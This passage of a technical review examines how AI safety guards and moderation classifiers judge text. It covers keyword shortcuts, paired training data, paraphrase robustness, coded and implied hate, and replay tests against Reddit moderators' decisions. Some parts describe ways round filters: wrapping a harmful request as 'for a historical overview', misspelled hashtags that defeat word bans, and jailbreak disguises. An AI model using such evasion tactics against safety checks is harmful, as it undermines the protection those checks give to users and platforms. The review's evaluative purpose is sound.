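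Zaratiana and colleagues picked these cases by hand and did not count how common each kind was. Some apparent false alarms were labeling errors. For example, one benchmark labels "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?" as safe, and GLiGuard flagged it. On XSTest's chatbot answers, a separate set from its prompts, GLiGuard's F1 was 0.74, compared with 0.95 for WildGuard and 0.92 for Qwen3Guard. Letting the harm-category output overrule a "safe" verdict lowered GLiGuard's score from 0.75 to 0.74, which the developers attribute to surface cues setting off the category classifier.

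### How a guard learns a keyword shortcut

If nearly every training example that contains "malware" is harmful, a guard can easily match the labels by treating the word itself as harmful. Training does not penalise this until the training data includes enough harmless examples with the same word. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a guard from the company Astroware AI, describes how such a model could reach high recall and still block teachers, journalists and people seeking help.

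The same report describes an unintended shortcut. To make the guard work in more languages, the developers translated the harmful examples but not the harmless ones. Non-Latin script therefore separated the two classes in the training data, and an early version of the guard learned to treat such text as dangerous. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty, although the sentence contains no suspicious words.

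Developers can also build word statistics into training on purpose. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained a guard called LEG to judge a prompt and mark the words that justify the verdict. They counted how often each word appeared in safe and unsafe uses and calculated how one-sided it was:

δ = |*c*(safe) − *c*(unsafe)| / (*c*(safe) + *c*(unsafe))

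If "kill" appeared 90 times in unsafe uses and 10 times in safe ones, δ would be 0.8. When LEG fails to mark the "kill" in a question about killing a person, training multiplies the penalty by up to 1 + δ, or 1.8. When it wrongly marks the "kill" in a question about a computer process, the penalty does not increase, because the word is usually unsafe. The increase therefore always favours the more common use. Islam and Surdeanu point out that the model still predicts from the whole sentence and still has to get the unusual cases right. The extra term, together with a related adjustment, improved F1 in 22 of 36 comparisons, so its effect, good or bad, is not large.

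Li and colleagues looked for shortcuts directly when they built PIGuard. After a first round of training, they gave the guard every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so each flag exposed a shortcut. They then had a language model write harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens and retrained the guard with those sentences added. This reduces reactions to single tokens, but the search did not cover phrases. In the contract test, PIGuard still flagged about a tenth of the harmless documents.

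### Paired training examples

HaloGuard's developers tried to prevent shortcuts by putting matched pairs into the training data. They wrote a policy with 2,416 narrow kinds of harmful request and used language models to generate examples of each. For every kind, they also specified a harmless counterpart on the same subject. The entry for arson, for instance, lists "accelerant", "pour pattern" and "ignition point" as words shared with fire investigation. A harmful prompt might be "How can I use an accelerant without being caught?", and its harmless counterpart "How do investigators detect an accelerant?"

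Each mirror takes one of nine legitimate angles, including law, history, science, journalism and crime detection. A single call to the language model produces both halves of a pair, so they also share a tone and style. The developers add disguises such as role-play to both halves so that the disguise doesn't become a sign of harm. They also keep both halves in the same part of the data, because if one were in training and the other in the test, the guard might do well by recognising the topic.

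Of the 1,259,451 examples in the final collection, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful subject, and 17% are ordinary. On seven English benchmarks, the smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average recall of 90.5% and a false positive rate of 4.3%. After reviewing its errors, the developers attributed most of the apparent misses to bad labels, but judged 97% of the reviewed false alarms to be real mistakes.

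These results do not show that the pairs removed the shortcut, because the developers do not compare the guard with one trained on the same data without pairs. They also report no XSTest score, but one would be hard to interpret because the training material includes about 21,000 records derived from XSTest.

Corll's much simpler word-count classifier gives better evidence that pairing works, since it improved with paired data. But even with paired data, it still added up weights for phrases, and it flagged about half of the security documents that quoted attacks.

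HaloGuard could learn a similar shortcut, because the wording differs within its pairs. The harmless mirrors refer to statutes, court cases, agencies and historical events, so a guard can separate many pairs by treating such words as signs of harmlessness, much as the word-count classifier in the first section did with "police" and "said". An attacker could then try to evade the guard by asking for a recipe "for a historical overview". Pairs that differed only in who does what to whom would prevent this, but they are difficult to write in large numbers.

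Balancing the languages also fixed only part of the script problem. In the developers' multilingual test, the smaller model flagged 22.1% of safe English prompts, 62.7% of those in Southeast Asian languages and 68.5% of those in Indic languages such as Hindi and Tamil. The larger model, with four billion parameters, still flagged 60.7% of the Indic ones. It missed few harmful prompts in Indic languages, but a guard that flags most safe messages is of little use to people who speak those languages. The developers blame thin coverage, since harmful examples make up a smaller share of the Indic data than of the English data, and translation models refused to translate some harmful examples.

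### Use and mention

Someone who writes "He called vaccines poison, and that is a lie" mentions a false claim to reject it, rather than using the words to make the claim. The distinction between use and mention matters for moderation because people who report abuse, argue against it or teach about it often have to repeat it. The streaming service Twitch, for example, has blocked supportive messages that contained sensitive words.

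Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* that the general language models of the time often failed to distinguish use from mention. This led the models to label replies to hate speech as hateful and replies to misinformation as misinformation. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced these errors, so a written policy can help.

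GLiGuard, a trained guard from 2026, made the same kind of mistake when it treated discussing a sensitive subject as endorsing harm. The problem is therefore not limited to the models Gligorić and colleagues tested.

Guards can also flag a safe answer because the request before it was unsafe. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe chatbot answers with a safe request and then with an unsafe one, and told the guards to judge only the answer. With the unsafe request, the share of answers flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard, 21 for Llama Guard 3 and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It hardly changed for NemoGuard and ShieldGemma, which have separate instructions for judging requests and answers.

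Although an answer like "Yes, that would work" can be harmless or dangerous depending on the question, these answers were safe in both settings, so a higher flag rate was an error. If a developer uses such a guard to grade a chatbot, it could mark a good refusal as a failure because the request was harmful.

### Do language models understand the text?

Developers often say that a language model understands a message, while a keyword filter only matches words in it. Part of the disagreement over this claim is about what "understand" means. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they define as a relation between that form and something outside language, such as a speaker's intent. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate their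 replies, but it cannot help when one of them describes a bear attack and asks what to do. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reply in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* that many words have no object to refer to and that much of meaning lies in how concepts relate to one another. They argue that a model's internal states may capture those relations without any contact with the objects. Both sides could accept every test result in this section without changing their views, because they disagree about what counts as meaning.

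A developer can ask a narrower question: what do a guard's verdicts depend on? The possible answers make different predictions.

- **A larger word list.** Each suspicious word or phrase adds to the case for a flag wherever it appears. Matched sentences should get similar verdicts, and harmless sentences with more trigger words should be flagged more often.
- **Words weighted by context.** "Kill" adds a lot next to "you" and little next to "process". The guard should do well in contexts that were common in training. In short or unfamiliar texts it should fall back on a word's usual associations.
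- **Judgement of function.** The verdict depends on what the text does. It should stay the same in unfamiliar settings as long as the act does, and change when the act changes, however similar the words.

The larger-list explanation fits Granite's errors on NotInject and the contract guards that gave nearly every sentence the maximum score, but it fits XSTest badly. A list containing the words that XSTest's harmful and harmless sentences share would flag both at almost the same rate, whereas ARBITER's recall was 92 points higher than its false positive rate. Reassuring words could explain some of this gap, since the harmless sentences differ from the harmful ones in other ways. But if a list gives "kill" one fixed weight, every harmless use would need a reassuring word to offset it.

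LLaDA-Guard makes the context-weighting reading almost literal. It estimates how probable the text would be if its label were "unsafe" and how probable if it were "safe", and flags the text if the first is higher. To do this, it hides a random sample of the words and predicts them from the rest. Its score is approximately

Σ [log *p*(word | other words, unsafe) − log *p*(word | other words, safe)]

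Like logistic regression, this method adds up one number per word, but the number for "kill" depends on the words around it. Lek and colleagues argue that this discourages shortcuts because the guard must account for the whole text. On XSTest, which is designed to expose keyword shortcuts, the method barely improved on having the same model output a verdict directly (F1 of 0.888 compared with 0.886). It helped more when the guard classified chatbot answers.

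Context weighting also explains the mistakes of several other guards. A guard that weights words by context would flag a fragment such as "Like a gun?" because nothing nearby lowers the weight of "gun". The same guard can also do well on XSTest and poorly on AEGIS 2.0 or PHTest, because the contexts differ. And if words in the request affect the weights of words in the answer, the guard can mistake a safe answer to a harmful question for a dangerous one.

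An experiment with LEG also appears to support this reading, but less decisively. Islam and Surdeanu hid the words that LEG had marked as unsafe and ran it again. The large version's F1 on AEGIS 2.0 fell from 0.88 to 0.66 with one word hidden, and to 0.38 with three. The F1 of a version trained and tested on another collection, WildGuardMix, fell only from 0.88 to 0.78 with three words hidden. LEG clearly relies on a few words, especially on AEGIS 2.0. But hiding "kill" in "How do I kill my neighbour?" also removes the evidence that a careful human would use, so the experiment does not show whether LEG weighs words by their context or judges their function.

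The best evidence that classifiers judge a sentence by its function comes from the contract test, where Claude Opus 4.8's verdict followed the purpose of an instruction rather than its wording. Context weighting could also explain this result, but the weights would have to depend so completely on the sentence's purpose that both explanations would predict the same verdicts. However, the task was narrow and the prompt defined it closely. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 fits the function explanation less well, because its verdict on a harmless request changed with the surrounding text even though the request's purpose stayed the same. The 2024 models also confused use with mention, which counts against this explanation too.

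A guard's written reasons do not reliably show why it reached its verdict. Two people checked 200 explanations from a version of ARBITER trained on AEGIS 2.0 and found that its comparison of the two arguments agreed with its final verdict in only about 85% of cases. In the rest, something other than the comparison ARBITER had just written produced the verdict. Training without written reasoning also gave better results in some settings. When trained on WildGuardMix, for instance, the version without reasoning had an F1 of 0.72 on a third dataset, ToxicChat, compared with 0.69 for the full method.

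Context weighting best describes how the small trained guards behave. They separate familiar uses of a sensitive word far better than a word list could, and they tend to make errors when the context is thin, unfamiliar or comes from another speaker. Judgement of function is still a reasonable description of the largest prompted models' results on one well-defined task.

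## Harmful content in different words

The tests with sensitive words kept the suspicious word and changed what the sentence did. The opposite test keeps the harmful act and changes the wording. People reword harmful messages to get past a filter, but also simply because they talk differently. Take the threat "I will kill you tomorrow." A writer can change it in four ways:

| Change | Example | What would help a word list |
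| --- | --- | --- |
| Spelling | "I will k1ll you tomorrow." | Text normalisation |
| Synonym | "I will murder you tomorrow." | A longer list |
| Full paraphrase | "By tomorrow night you'll be gone, and I'll be the reason." | At best, patterns for common phrasings |
| Implied meaning | "It would be a shame if your brakes failed tomorrow." | Nothing |

Text normalisation converts a message to a standard form before matching, for example by turning digits back into letters and removing punctuation inside words. Adding synonyms such as "murder" to the list catches more harmful messages, but it also flags messages about murder mysteries. A list has little to match when the harmful meaning is paraphrased or implied, because nearly every message containing words such as "gone" or "brakes" is harmless.

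### Changed spellings and longer lists

In 2012 Instagram restricted 17 hashtags popular in communities that promote eating disorders, hiding some from search results and putting warnings on others. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) describes a study of 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. Users mostly dropped the restricted tags and switched to near-identical spellings, on average 40 for each tag, so the list would have needed about 680 entries instead of 17. Posts with the new spellings drew 15% to 30% more likes and comments than those with the originals. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues found in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017) that spelling variation in this community became more frequent over time.

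Simple normalisation would have missed many of these tags, because users had swapped or dropped letters. A program could also flag any word within one letter of a listed word, but it would then flag "skill" if "kill" were on the list. Classifiers that count short character sequences work better, as they did in Majhi and colleagues' test with disguised spellings.

The usual remedy for new words is a longer list. Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025), in *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, started with 749 hateful words and searched for others that appear in similar contexts on Twitter. They checked the candidates by hand and threw out 36%. The longest list had 1,433 words. A random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) with this list among its inputs had a recall of 93% on hateful tweets, compared with 74% for the original list. Its precision also rose from 74% to 86%.

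Two lists of about 1,000 words, built by other methods, lowered the same classifier's recall to around 70%, so length alone did not produce the gain. A second type of classifier apparently lost recall even with the longest list, but its results may be a copying error because they are identical to those of a different classifier with a different list.

Ali and colleagues also combined the list with a small language model. The combination missed a post that called people "xenophobes" and "halfwits", which were not on the list, while a commercial classifier caught it. The combination did flag "typical sigma behavior", which the researchers counted as a success but many readers would call a false alarm. New slang will often cause this problem because people use it in both hostile and harmless ways.

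Word lists have the same weakness when a chatbot writes the text. *Nevermind* (Kim, 2024) describes blocking words by setting their probability to zero as the model writes. The model then substituted similar words or misspellings. This can happen without any intent to evade the filter, because the next most probable wording is often a synonym.

### Measuring the effect of a rewrite

Suppose researchers rewrite *N* harmful texts without changing their meaning. A detector stops flagging *L* of them and starts flagging *G* that it had missed. Then

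drop in recall = (*L* − *G*)/*N*

flip rate = (*L* + *G*)/*N*

The flip rate is the share of texts whose verdict changes in either direction. The two measures might have the following values for 100 invented threats.

| | Flagged before | Flagged after | Lost | Gained | Drop in recall | Flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword filter | 60 | 20 | 42 | 2 | 40 points | 44% |
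| Language model | 80 | 76 | 12 | 8 | 4 points | 20% |

The language model's recall hardly changes when content is reworded, even though one in five of its verdicts depends on the wording. Comparing only recall would therefore make the model seem almost unaffected by rewording.

A rewrite can flip a verdict in either direction, because it can add a suspicious cue as well as remove one. A flip can also correct a mistake. For example, changing "How do I kill a frozen process?" to "How do I stop a frozen program?" removes a keyword filter's false alarm. A flip therefore proves that the detector is inconsistent, but not which of its verdicts was wrong. A low flip rate doesn't guarantee quality either, since a detector that never flags anything has a flip rate of zero.

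*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) uses a stricter measure. Each text is paraphrased several times and is counted as flipped if at least one paraphrase gets a different verdict from the original. The share of flipped texts grows with the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of getting a different verdict, then with ten paraphrases per text, 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of the texts would be counted as flipped.

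Both versions depend on the rewrite deserving the same verdict, which a person has to check. Pinneri and Louizos left most of the checking to Qwen 1.5 4B, the same small language model that had written the paraphrases. On a separate set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs Qwen accepted met the researchers' standard. Keeping only its most confident answers raised this to 92% but found less than 7% of the pairs that met the standard.

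In one published example, rewriting "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" as "They should go back to their own country" lowered Llama Guard 3's safety score from 0.50 to 0.02. A careful moderator might also judge these sentences differently, since the first could come from an immigration notice and the second is a familiar xenophobic taunt. In another example, the guard made a clear mistake. A call to seclude mentally disabled people from society scored 0.26, but a politer version that recommended separating them for their own protection scored 0.87.

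### Guard models on paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos tested three guards, each in two sizes, on chatbot answers to prompts from ToxiGen, a collection about hate towards social groups. The guards gave each answer a safety score from 0 to 1. The table shows the share of answers with at least one paraphrase that flipped the guard's verdict, grouped by the guard's score for the original answer.

| Guard | Original clearly unsafe (0.25 or less) | In between | Original clearly safe (0.75 or more) |
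| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Paraphrasing almost never changed a confident "safe" verdict, but it changed between a third and three quarters of the confident "unsafe" ones. The second finding is less certain, because round figures such as 75% and 60% suggest that some guards rated only a handful of answers clearly unsafe. Qwen may also have softened hostile answers as it rewrote them, in which case some of the changed verdicts were correct.

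In an example chosen by the researchers, one guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." a score of 0.41. Both sentences are refusals, and the only alarming thing in the second is the word "unsafe", so the guard seems to have reacted to that word much as a keyword filter would.

Rewrites in unusual styles flipped the guards' labels far more often than ordinary paraphrases did. Depending on the guard, between 6% and 49% of the clearly safe answers had their label flipped by at least one rewrite in the style of Shakespeare, a legal document, a melodrama or a pirate.

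Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all paraphrases of an answer similar scores. Average flip rates on ordinary paraphrases fell by 45% to 81%, and accuracy on a separate safety test rose for five of the six guards. A simpler method, which pulled each score towards the average for its group of paraphrases, often gave even lower flip rates, but it did so by making the guards rate more answers as safe, and accuracy fell. Even with the better method, three of the six guards flipped their verdicts on clearly safe answers in the unusual styles more often after training than before.

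Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, report much steadier verdicts from newer models. Their guards monitor AI agents and decide whether to block an agent's next action. The researchers took 1,220 labelled actions and reworded the user's request in six ways in English, without changing the action. People read every English rewrite. Models can give different verdicts on identical text, so the researchers also measured how many verdicts flipped when only the spacing changed, and subtracted that figure from the flips after rewording.

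Across the six rewordings, no general-purpose model's rate of changed verdicts rose more than 1.4 percentage points above this baseline. For four guards built specifically for agents, the increase ranged from 1.3 to 3.5 points. Translation had a larger effect. ShieldAgent, one of these guards, changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili, compared with 1.6% when only the spacing changed.

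However, the requests may not have mattered much. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gave exactly the same verdicts with the requests removed as with the original requests, so it could evidently judge the action from the rest of the record. Its stability is good for people who word their requests differently, but it doesn't show that the model would recognise a harmful action described in different words.

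None of these paraphrase studies tested a keyword filter or hand-written rules on the rewrites given to the language models. A filter's result can change only when a rewrite adds or removes a match, and how often this happens depends on the keyword list and the rewrites. The size of the language models' advantage on paraphrases is therefore still unmeasured.

### Harmful requests in specialist language

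A keyword filter can also miss a harmful request because it uses specialist terms that few people know. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk. Someone who asks how to obscure high haircuts is asking for help with misrepresentation, but the request contains no word that a general blocklist would include.

The example comes from *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a test of 2,275 requests and request–answer pairs from finance, medicine and law. GPT-4o wrote harmful requests around technical terms, and three other language models labelled them. Authors with banking experience checked the finance labels and agreed closely with the models, but no doctors or lawyers checked the medical and legal labels.

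| Detector | F1 on requests |
| --- | --- |
| Perspective | 0.003 |
| Detoxify | 0.005 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.005 |
| Azure | 0.14 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.17 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.71 |
| WildGuard | 0.84 |
| ExpGuard | 0.93 |

The first three detectors flagged almost none of the harmful requests, partly because Perspective and Detoxify are designed to detect abusive language, while this test includes fraud and unqualified professional advice. All three are trained classifiers rather than word lists, so their failure doesn't show how a word list would perform.

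ExpGuard, the researchers' own guard, was trained on examples made in the same way as the test. Without the specialist examples in its training data, its F1 fell eight points to 0.85, about the same as WildGuard's. General training therefore accounts for most of its score, and familiarity with this kind of request accounts for the other eight points. It is unknown whether that gain would carry over to other specialist language, such as engineering jargon.

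A list of technical terms worked well for removing weapons-related biology from training data, but the aim there was to remove an entire subject. Finance, medicine and law are legitimate subjects, and whether a request about them is harmful depends on what the person wants to do. Choi and colleagues based their harmless requests on encyclopedia articles about the same fields, so a list of terms from those fields would probably flag both harmless and harmful requests.

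Choi and colleagues also found that Llama Guard 3 and another family of guards detected harmful requests more often after the researchers had disguised them with known jailbreak methods. They suspect that the guards recognised the form of the disguise after failing to detect the harm in the plain request. If so, these guards were matching wording on the requests where understanding the subject would have helped most.

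### Coded words

Coded vocabulary gives an ordinary word a private meaning. Ali and colleagues recount that in 2016, users of 4chan's politics board replaced slurs with the names of technology companies such as Google and Skype. A moderator who added those names to a keyword filter would also block ordinary conversations about the companies.

A language model can use the rest of the message to work out that "Google" refers to people, and a moderator can explain a new code in the prompt. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) describes HateGuard, a method that prompts a model to reason step by step about newly emerging kinds of hate on Twitter. With GPT-4, HateGuard reached an F1 of 0.90 to 0.99, and it adapted to new terms faster than earlier trained classifiers. *IYKYK* (2025) describes an experiment on 300 antisemitic dog whistles, phrases whose hateful meaning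 only insiders recognise. A language model explained them better when the prompt defined the term "dog whistle".

Giving a language model a word's definition does not always change its moderation decision. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested language models on three slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. Explicit definitions affected the models' justifications more than their decisions. It is apparently easier for a model to recognize that a word has two meanings than to work out which one a writer intends.

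*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) directly tested whether language models can detect coded language, though in Chinese online reviews rather than in hate speech. Its title translates a phrase that reviewers use to complain about food. The models received a definition and examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest recall but lower precision, while the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B had the highest precision. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best F1.

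### Implied hate

A comment can imply hate without using slurs or coded terms. In one example from *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026), a commenter says that someone's skilful movements are what one would expect "from a cotton picker", an allusion to slavery. In another, a commenter swears while praising a video game player. A filter based on a list of swear words would miss the insult and flag the praise.

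*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 on four collections, two with mostly implied hate and two with mostly explicit hate. The table gives each service's miss rates.

| Service | ToxiGen (implied) | SBIC (implied) | HateXplain (explicit) | Civil Comments (explicit) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 52% | 25% | 20% | 8% |
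| Google | 36% | 22% | 4% | 2% |
| Microsoft | 64% | 42% | 10% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 33% or 54% | 53% | 9% | 26% |
| Perspective | 75% | 55% | 21% | 21% |

The published miss rate for OpenAI on ToxiGen is 33%, but its accuracy and false positive rate on that collection correspond to a miss rate of about 54%. With either figure, every service missed a larger share of the hate in both collections of implied hate than in either collection of explicit hate. Twitch's moderation shows the same weakness. The collections also differ in source and length, so the implicit wording may not explain the whole gap. Google had low miss rates, but it also flagged between 39% and 77% of the harmless texts.

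Some of the misses result from the threshold a service chooses. Perspective flagged only 1.2% of ToxiGen's harmless texts, and its AUC was 0.83, so its scores separated implied hate from harmless texts much better than its yes-or-no decisions did. A lower threshold would catch more of the hate.

Prompted language models do better, but most still miss more hate when it is implied than when it is stated openly. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) adapts HateCheck's approach to languages of Southeast Asia. In one of these languages, OpenAI's o3 recognised 98% of statements that openly gave a group negative traits and 88% of those that only implied something derogatory. Gemini's recall fell from 93% to 84%, and DeepSeek's from 54% to 38%. Nine of the twelve models did worse on the implied statements. According to *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier research found that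 GPT-4o frequently misinterpreted hate expressed through metaphor, and that ShieldGemma and Llama Guard often classified it as harmless.

There is some evidence that a longer word list adds little when the offensive words are absent. Ali and colleagues gave six small language models a word list as an extra input, and nearly doubling its length left F1 on a collection of implied hate unchanged for five of them. Many figures in their results repeat from model to model, so the exact scores should be read with caution.

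Word filtering can still reduce implied hate. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) scored the output of a small language model, Pythia-1B, with a classifier trained to detect implied toxicity. The score fell from 0.563 without a filter to 0.455 with word filtering and 0.410 with a general toxicity filter. Open and veiled insults probably tend to occur together, so blocking open insults also removes some veiled ones.

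## Agreement with human moderators

Researchers, paid annotators or other models supplied most of the labels in the tests so far. On a real platform, moderators decide what breaks the rules, and each community may have its own rules. Researchers can test a policy-prompted model against these decisions by giving it a community's written rules and some of the community's past posts, then comparing its verdicts with what the moderators did.

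OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) proposed comparing GPT-4's labels with experts' labels as a way to write policies. Experts draft a policy and label a few examples, called the golden set. GPT-4 then reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 to explain its choice, then they clarify the policy and repeat the process. OpenAI expected this to shorten a policy change from months to hours.

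The Decoder reported that, in OpenAI's results, GPT-4 labelled about as well as lightly trained moderators, while well-trained moderators did better in every area tested, often by a small margin. Semafor reported that GPT-4 did better than the lightly trained moderators. Agreement on the golden set would overstate how well the method works, because the experts keep rewriting the policy until they are satisfied with GPT-4's labels on those examples. A fair test needs examples that were not used to rewrite the policy.

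GPT-4 was a general model, but OpenAI trained later models specifically to apply policies, rewarding them for matching experts' judgments. It first did this for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, then released gpt-oss-safeguard as an open version of the approach. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test that gave the models several policies at once. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard got every label right on 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built from and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. One wrong label fails the whole text, so these scores understate how often the models get individual labels right. For example, a model with a 93% chance of getting each label right, independent of the others, would get all ten labels right on only 48% of texts if it were given ten policies.

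On two public datasets, the specialised models' F1 was only 2.5 to 4.2 points higher than the general models'. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard.

### Replays on Reddit

Reddit suits replay tests because volunteers run its communities, called subreddits, under their own rules. A joke insult is welcome in r/RoastMe but would break the civility rules of most other subreddits. *Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2023), an early replay test, gave GPT-3.5 the descriptions and rules of 95 popular subreddits. It sampled 1,000 comments from each subreddit: 500 that moderators had removed in 2016 and 2017 and 500 that had stayed up. For the median subreddit, GPT-3.5 had an accuracy of 64%, a precision of 83% and a recall of 40%. Missed violations made up 87% of its errors.

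The balanced sample raises that precision. If 5% of comments broke a rule and GPT-3.5 had the same recall and false positive rate (about 8%), only about one in five of its flags would be correct.

GPT-3.5's accuracy ranged from 82% on r/movies to 38% on r/askscience. The second figure does not fit the study's balanced sample, on which flagging nothing would score 50%. GPT-3.5 had 87% precision and 11% recall on r/askscience, which would give an accuracy of about 55%. Accuracy would fall to 38% only if moderators had removed about two thirds of the comments in the sample. The recall of 11% is still very poor, and Kumar and colleagues note that moderators of expert forums often need outside knowledge to make their decisions.

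GPT-3.5 also changed during the study. With the same prompts and comments, median recall fell from 63% to 40% and precision rose from 75% to 83% between the March and June 2023 versions. LLM-Mod, a similar system that researchers tested on nine subreddits, also erred toward allowing posts, passing 92% of acceptable posts but catching only 43% of violations.

Cao, Domingo and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity Detection is NOT all you Need*, looked more closely at r/AskHistorians, where volunteers answer questions about history. A moderator picked clear violations of each of the forum's 23 rules, usually 11 to 13 per rule, and the researchers tested GPT-4 and Llama 2 on them. They then showed the scores to 11 of the forum's 36 active moderators. For six rules, including those on sources, digressions and homework questions, most of these moderators considered neither model good enough to use.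 But they often disagreed about what was good enough. Some worried that false alarms would add work, while one would accept them because a tool that is often wrong is "still flagging things for my attention".

### Choosing the broken rule

Moderators often have to decide which rule a comment breaks as well as whether to remove it. *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is a multiple-choice test of this task, with 13,371 pairs of comments from 1,989 subreddits. In each pair, a moderator had publicly replied to one comment and cited a rule, while moderators had taken no action on the other, which came from the same discussion. For each comment, the model chooses among all the subreddit's rules and "No rules broken". A program that always picks "No rules broken" scores 50%.

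GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models, reached 57.7% accuracy. It chose the right rule for 43% of the violating comments and correctly passed 72% of the others. Its accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points higher when it was given the preceding discussion, the original post and labels for the participants than when it saw the comment alone. The open Qwen models scored between 37% and 52%, depending on their size and how much context they had.

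The scoring is strict, and a model that correctly detects a violation gets no credit if it picks a different rule from the one the moderator cited. In one example from a subreddit about Santa Monica, a user told another "You must work for Dell" and called a businessman a "right wing a-hole". The moderator cited the rule against accusing people of being paid shills, but GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respecting other users, so it got no credit.

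GPT-5.2 was most accurate on rules that most communities share, with 69% accuracy on civility and 63% on self-promotion. Its accuracy was below 50% on rules about low-effort comments, relevance and evidence. What counts as low effort depends on the community, and a short written rule may give little indication of how moderators judge it. A keyword list would have the same difficulty, except with low-effort comments that repeat stock phrases.

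The benchmark has no human score to compare with GPT-5.2's. Three of the researchers checked 100 labels using the moderator's reply, which usually names or describes the broken rule, yet all three chose the same rule in only 85 cases. Another moderator who saw only the comment would presumably match the original decision less often. GPT-5.2's score of 57.7% is therefore closer to what a competent person could achieve than to 100%, but nobody has measured the gap between the model and a person.

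### Learning from past decisions

Moderators learn how their community applies its rules by watching earlier decisions, and a model can learn this through training. In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained language models with fewer than 15 billion parameters on 150,000 comments from 15 subreddits. On average, the trained models had 11.5% higher accuracy and 25.7% higher recall than much larger models given no examples. Adding a few examples to the larger models' prompts helped only slightly.

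Samory, Pamfile and colleagues, in *Asking For It*, trained still smaller models, based on BERT, to pick the rule that a comment breaks. They used Reddit and Lemmy, a network of volunteer-run forums whose moderation logs are public. The better version, ModQ-Select, scores the comment against each rule and takes the highest score. Because it reads the rules as part of its input, it can work in a community that it did not see in training, though less well. Samory and colleagues also trained a word-count classifier for each community:

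| Macro-F1 | Word-count classifier | ModQ-Select |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lemmy, types of violation | 0.68–0.93 | 0.76–0.97 |
| Lemmy, acceptable or not | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Reddit, types of violation | 0.44–0.49 | 0.76–0.89 |
| Reddit, acceptable or not | 0.28 | 0.86 |

On Lemmy, the word-count classifier was within 0.10 of ModQ-Select on every type of violation. On Reddit, it did no better than random guessing, probably because it had too little to learn from, with an average of about 22 comments per community compared with 98 on Lemmy. ModQ-Select could combine what it learned from all communities, so its lead on Reddit comes from sharing data as well as from using a language model.

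A cheaper way to use past decisions is to put the most similar ones in the prompt. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested this with Jev, a model that reads ordinary text but returns a choice and a confidence score instead of writing a reply. On PluRule's test set, adding five similar decisions from the same subreddit to the full list of rules raised Jev's accuracy from 48.4% to 53.6%. In the six subreddits with the most data, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 65.1%. A second model, Laya, gained 1.4 percentage points on the test set but lost 1.4 in those six subreddits.

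Another of their experiments shows how the examples may help. On sentences labelled under Facebook's 41 hate-speech policies, Jev was right 29.4% of the time with the written policies alone, and 50.9% with five similar past cases and no policy text. Replacing the policy names in those cases with meaningless codes left accuracy slightly higher, at 52.5%. In that version Jev had no information about what the policies covered, so it could not have been applying them and must have relied on the resemblance between the new sentence and the past cases. The past cases also narrowed the list of possible answers, but accuracy was still 51.6% when Jev had both the cases and the full list.

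Jev's confidence score could help moderators decide what to check by hand. On posts from the social network Bluesky, Jev had a confidence of at least 0.8 on 72% of its decisions, and 94% of those were correct. On PluRule's test set, 41% of decisions met the same threshold, but only 68% of those were correct, so a community that automated them would get about a third wrong.

### What the moderators' record contains

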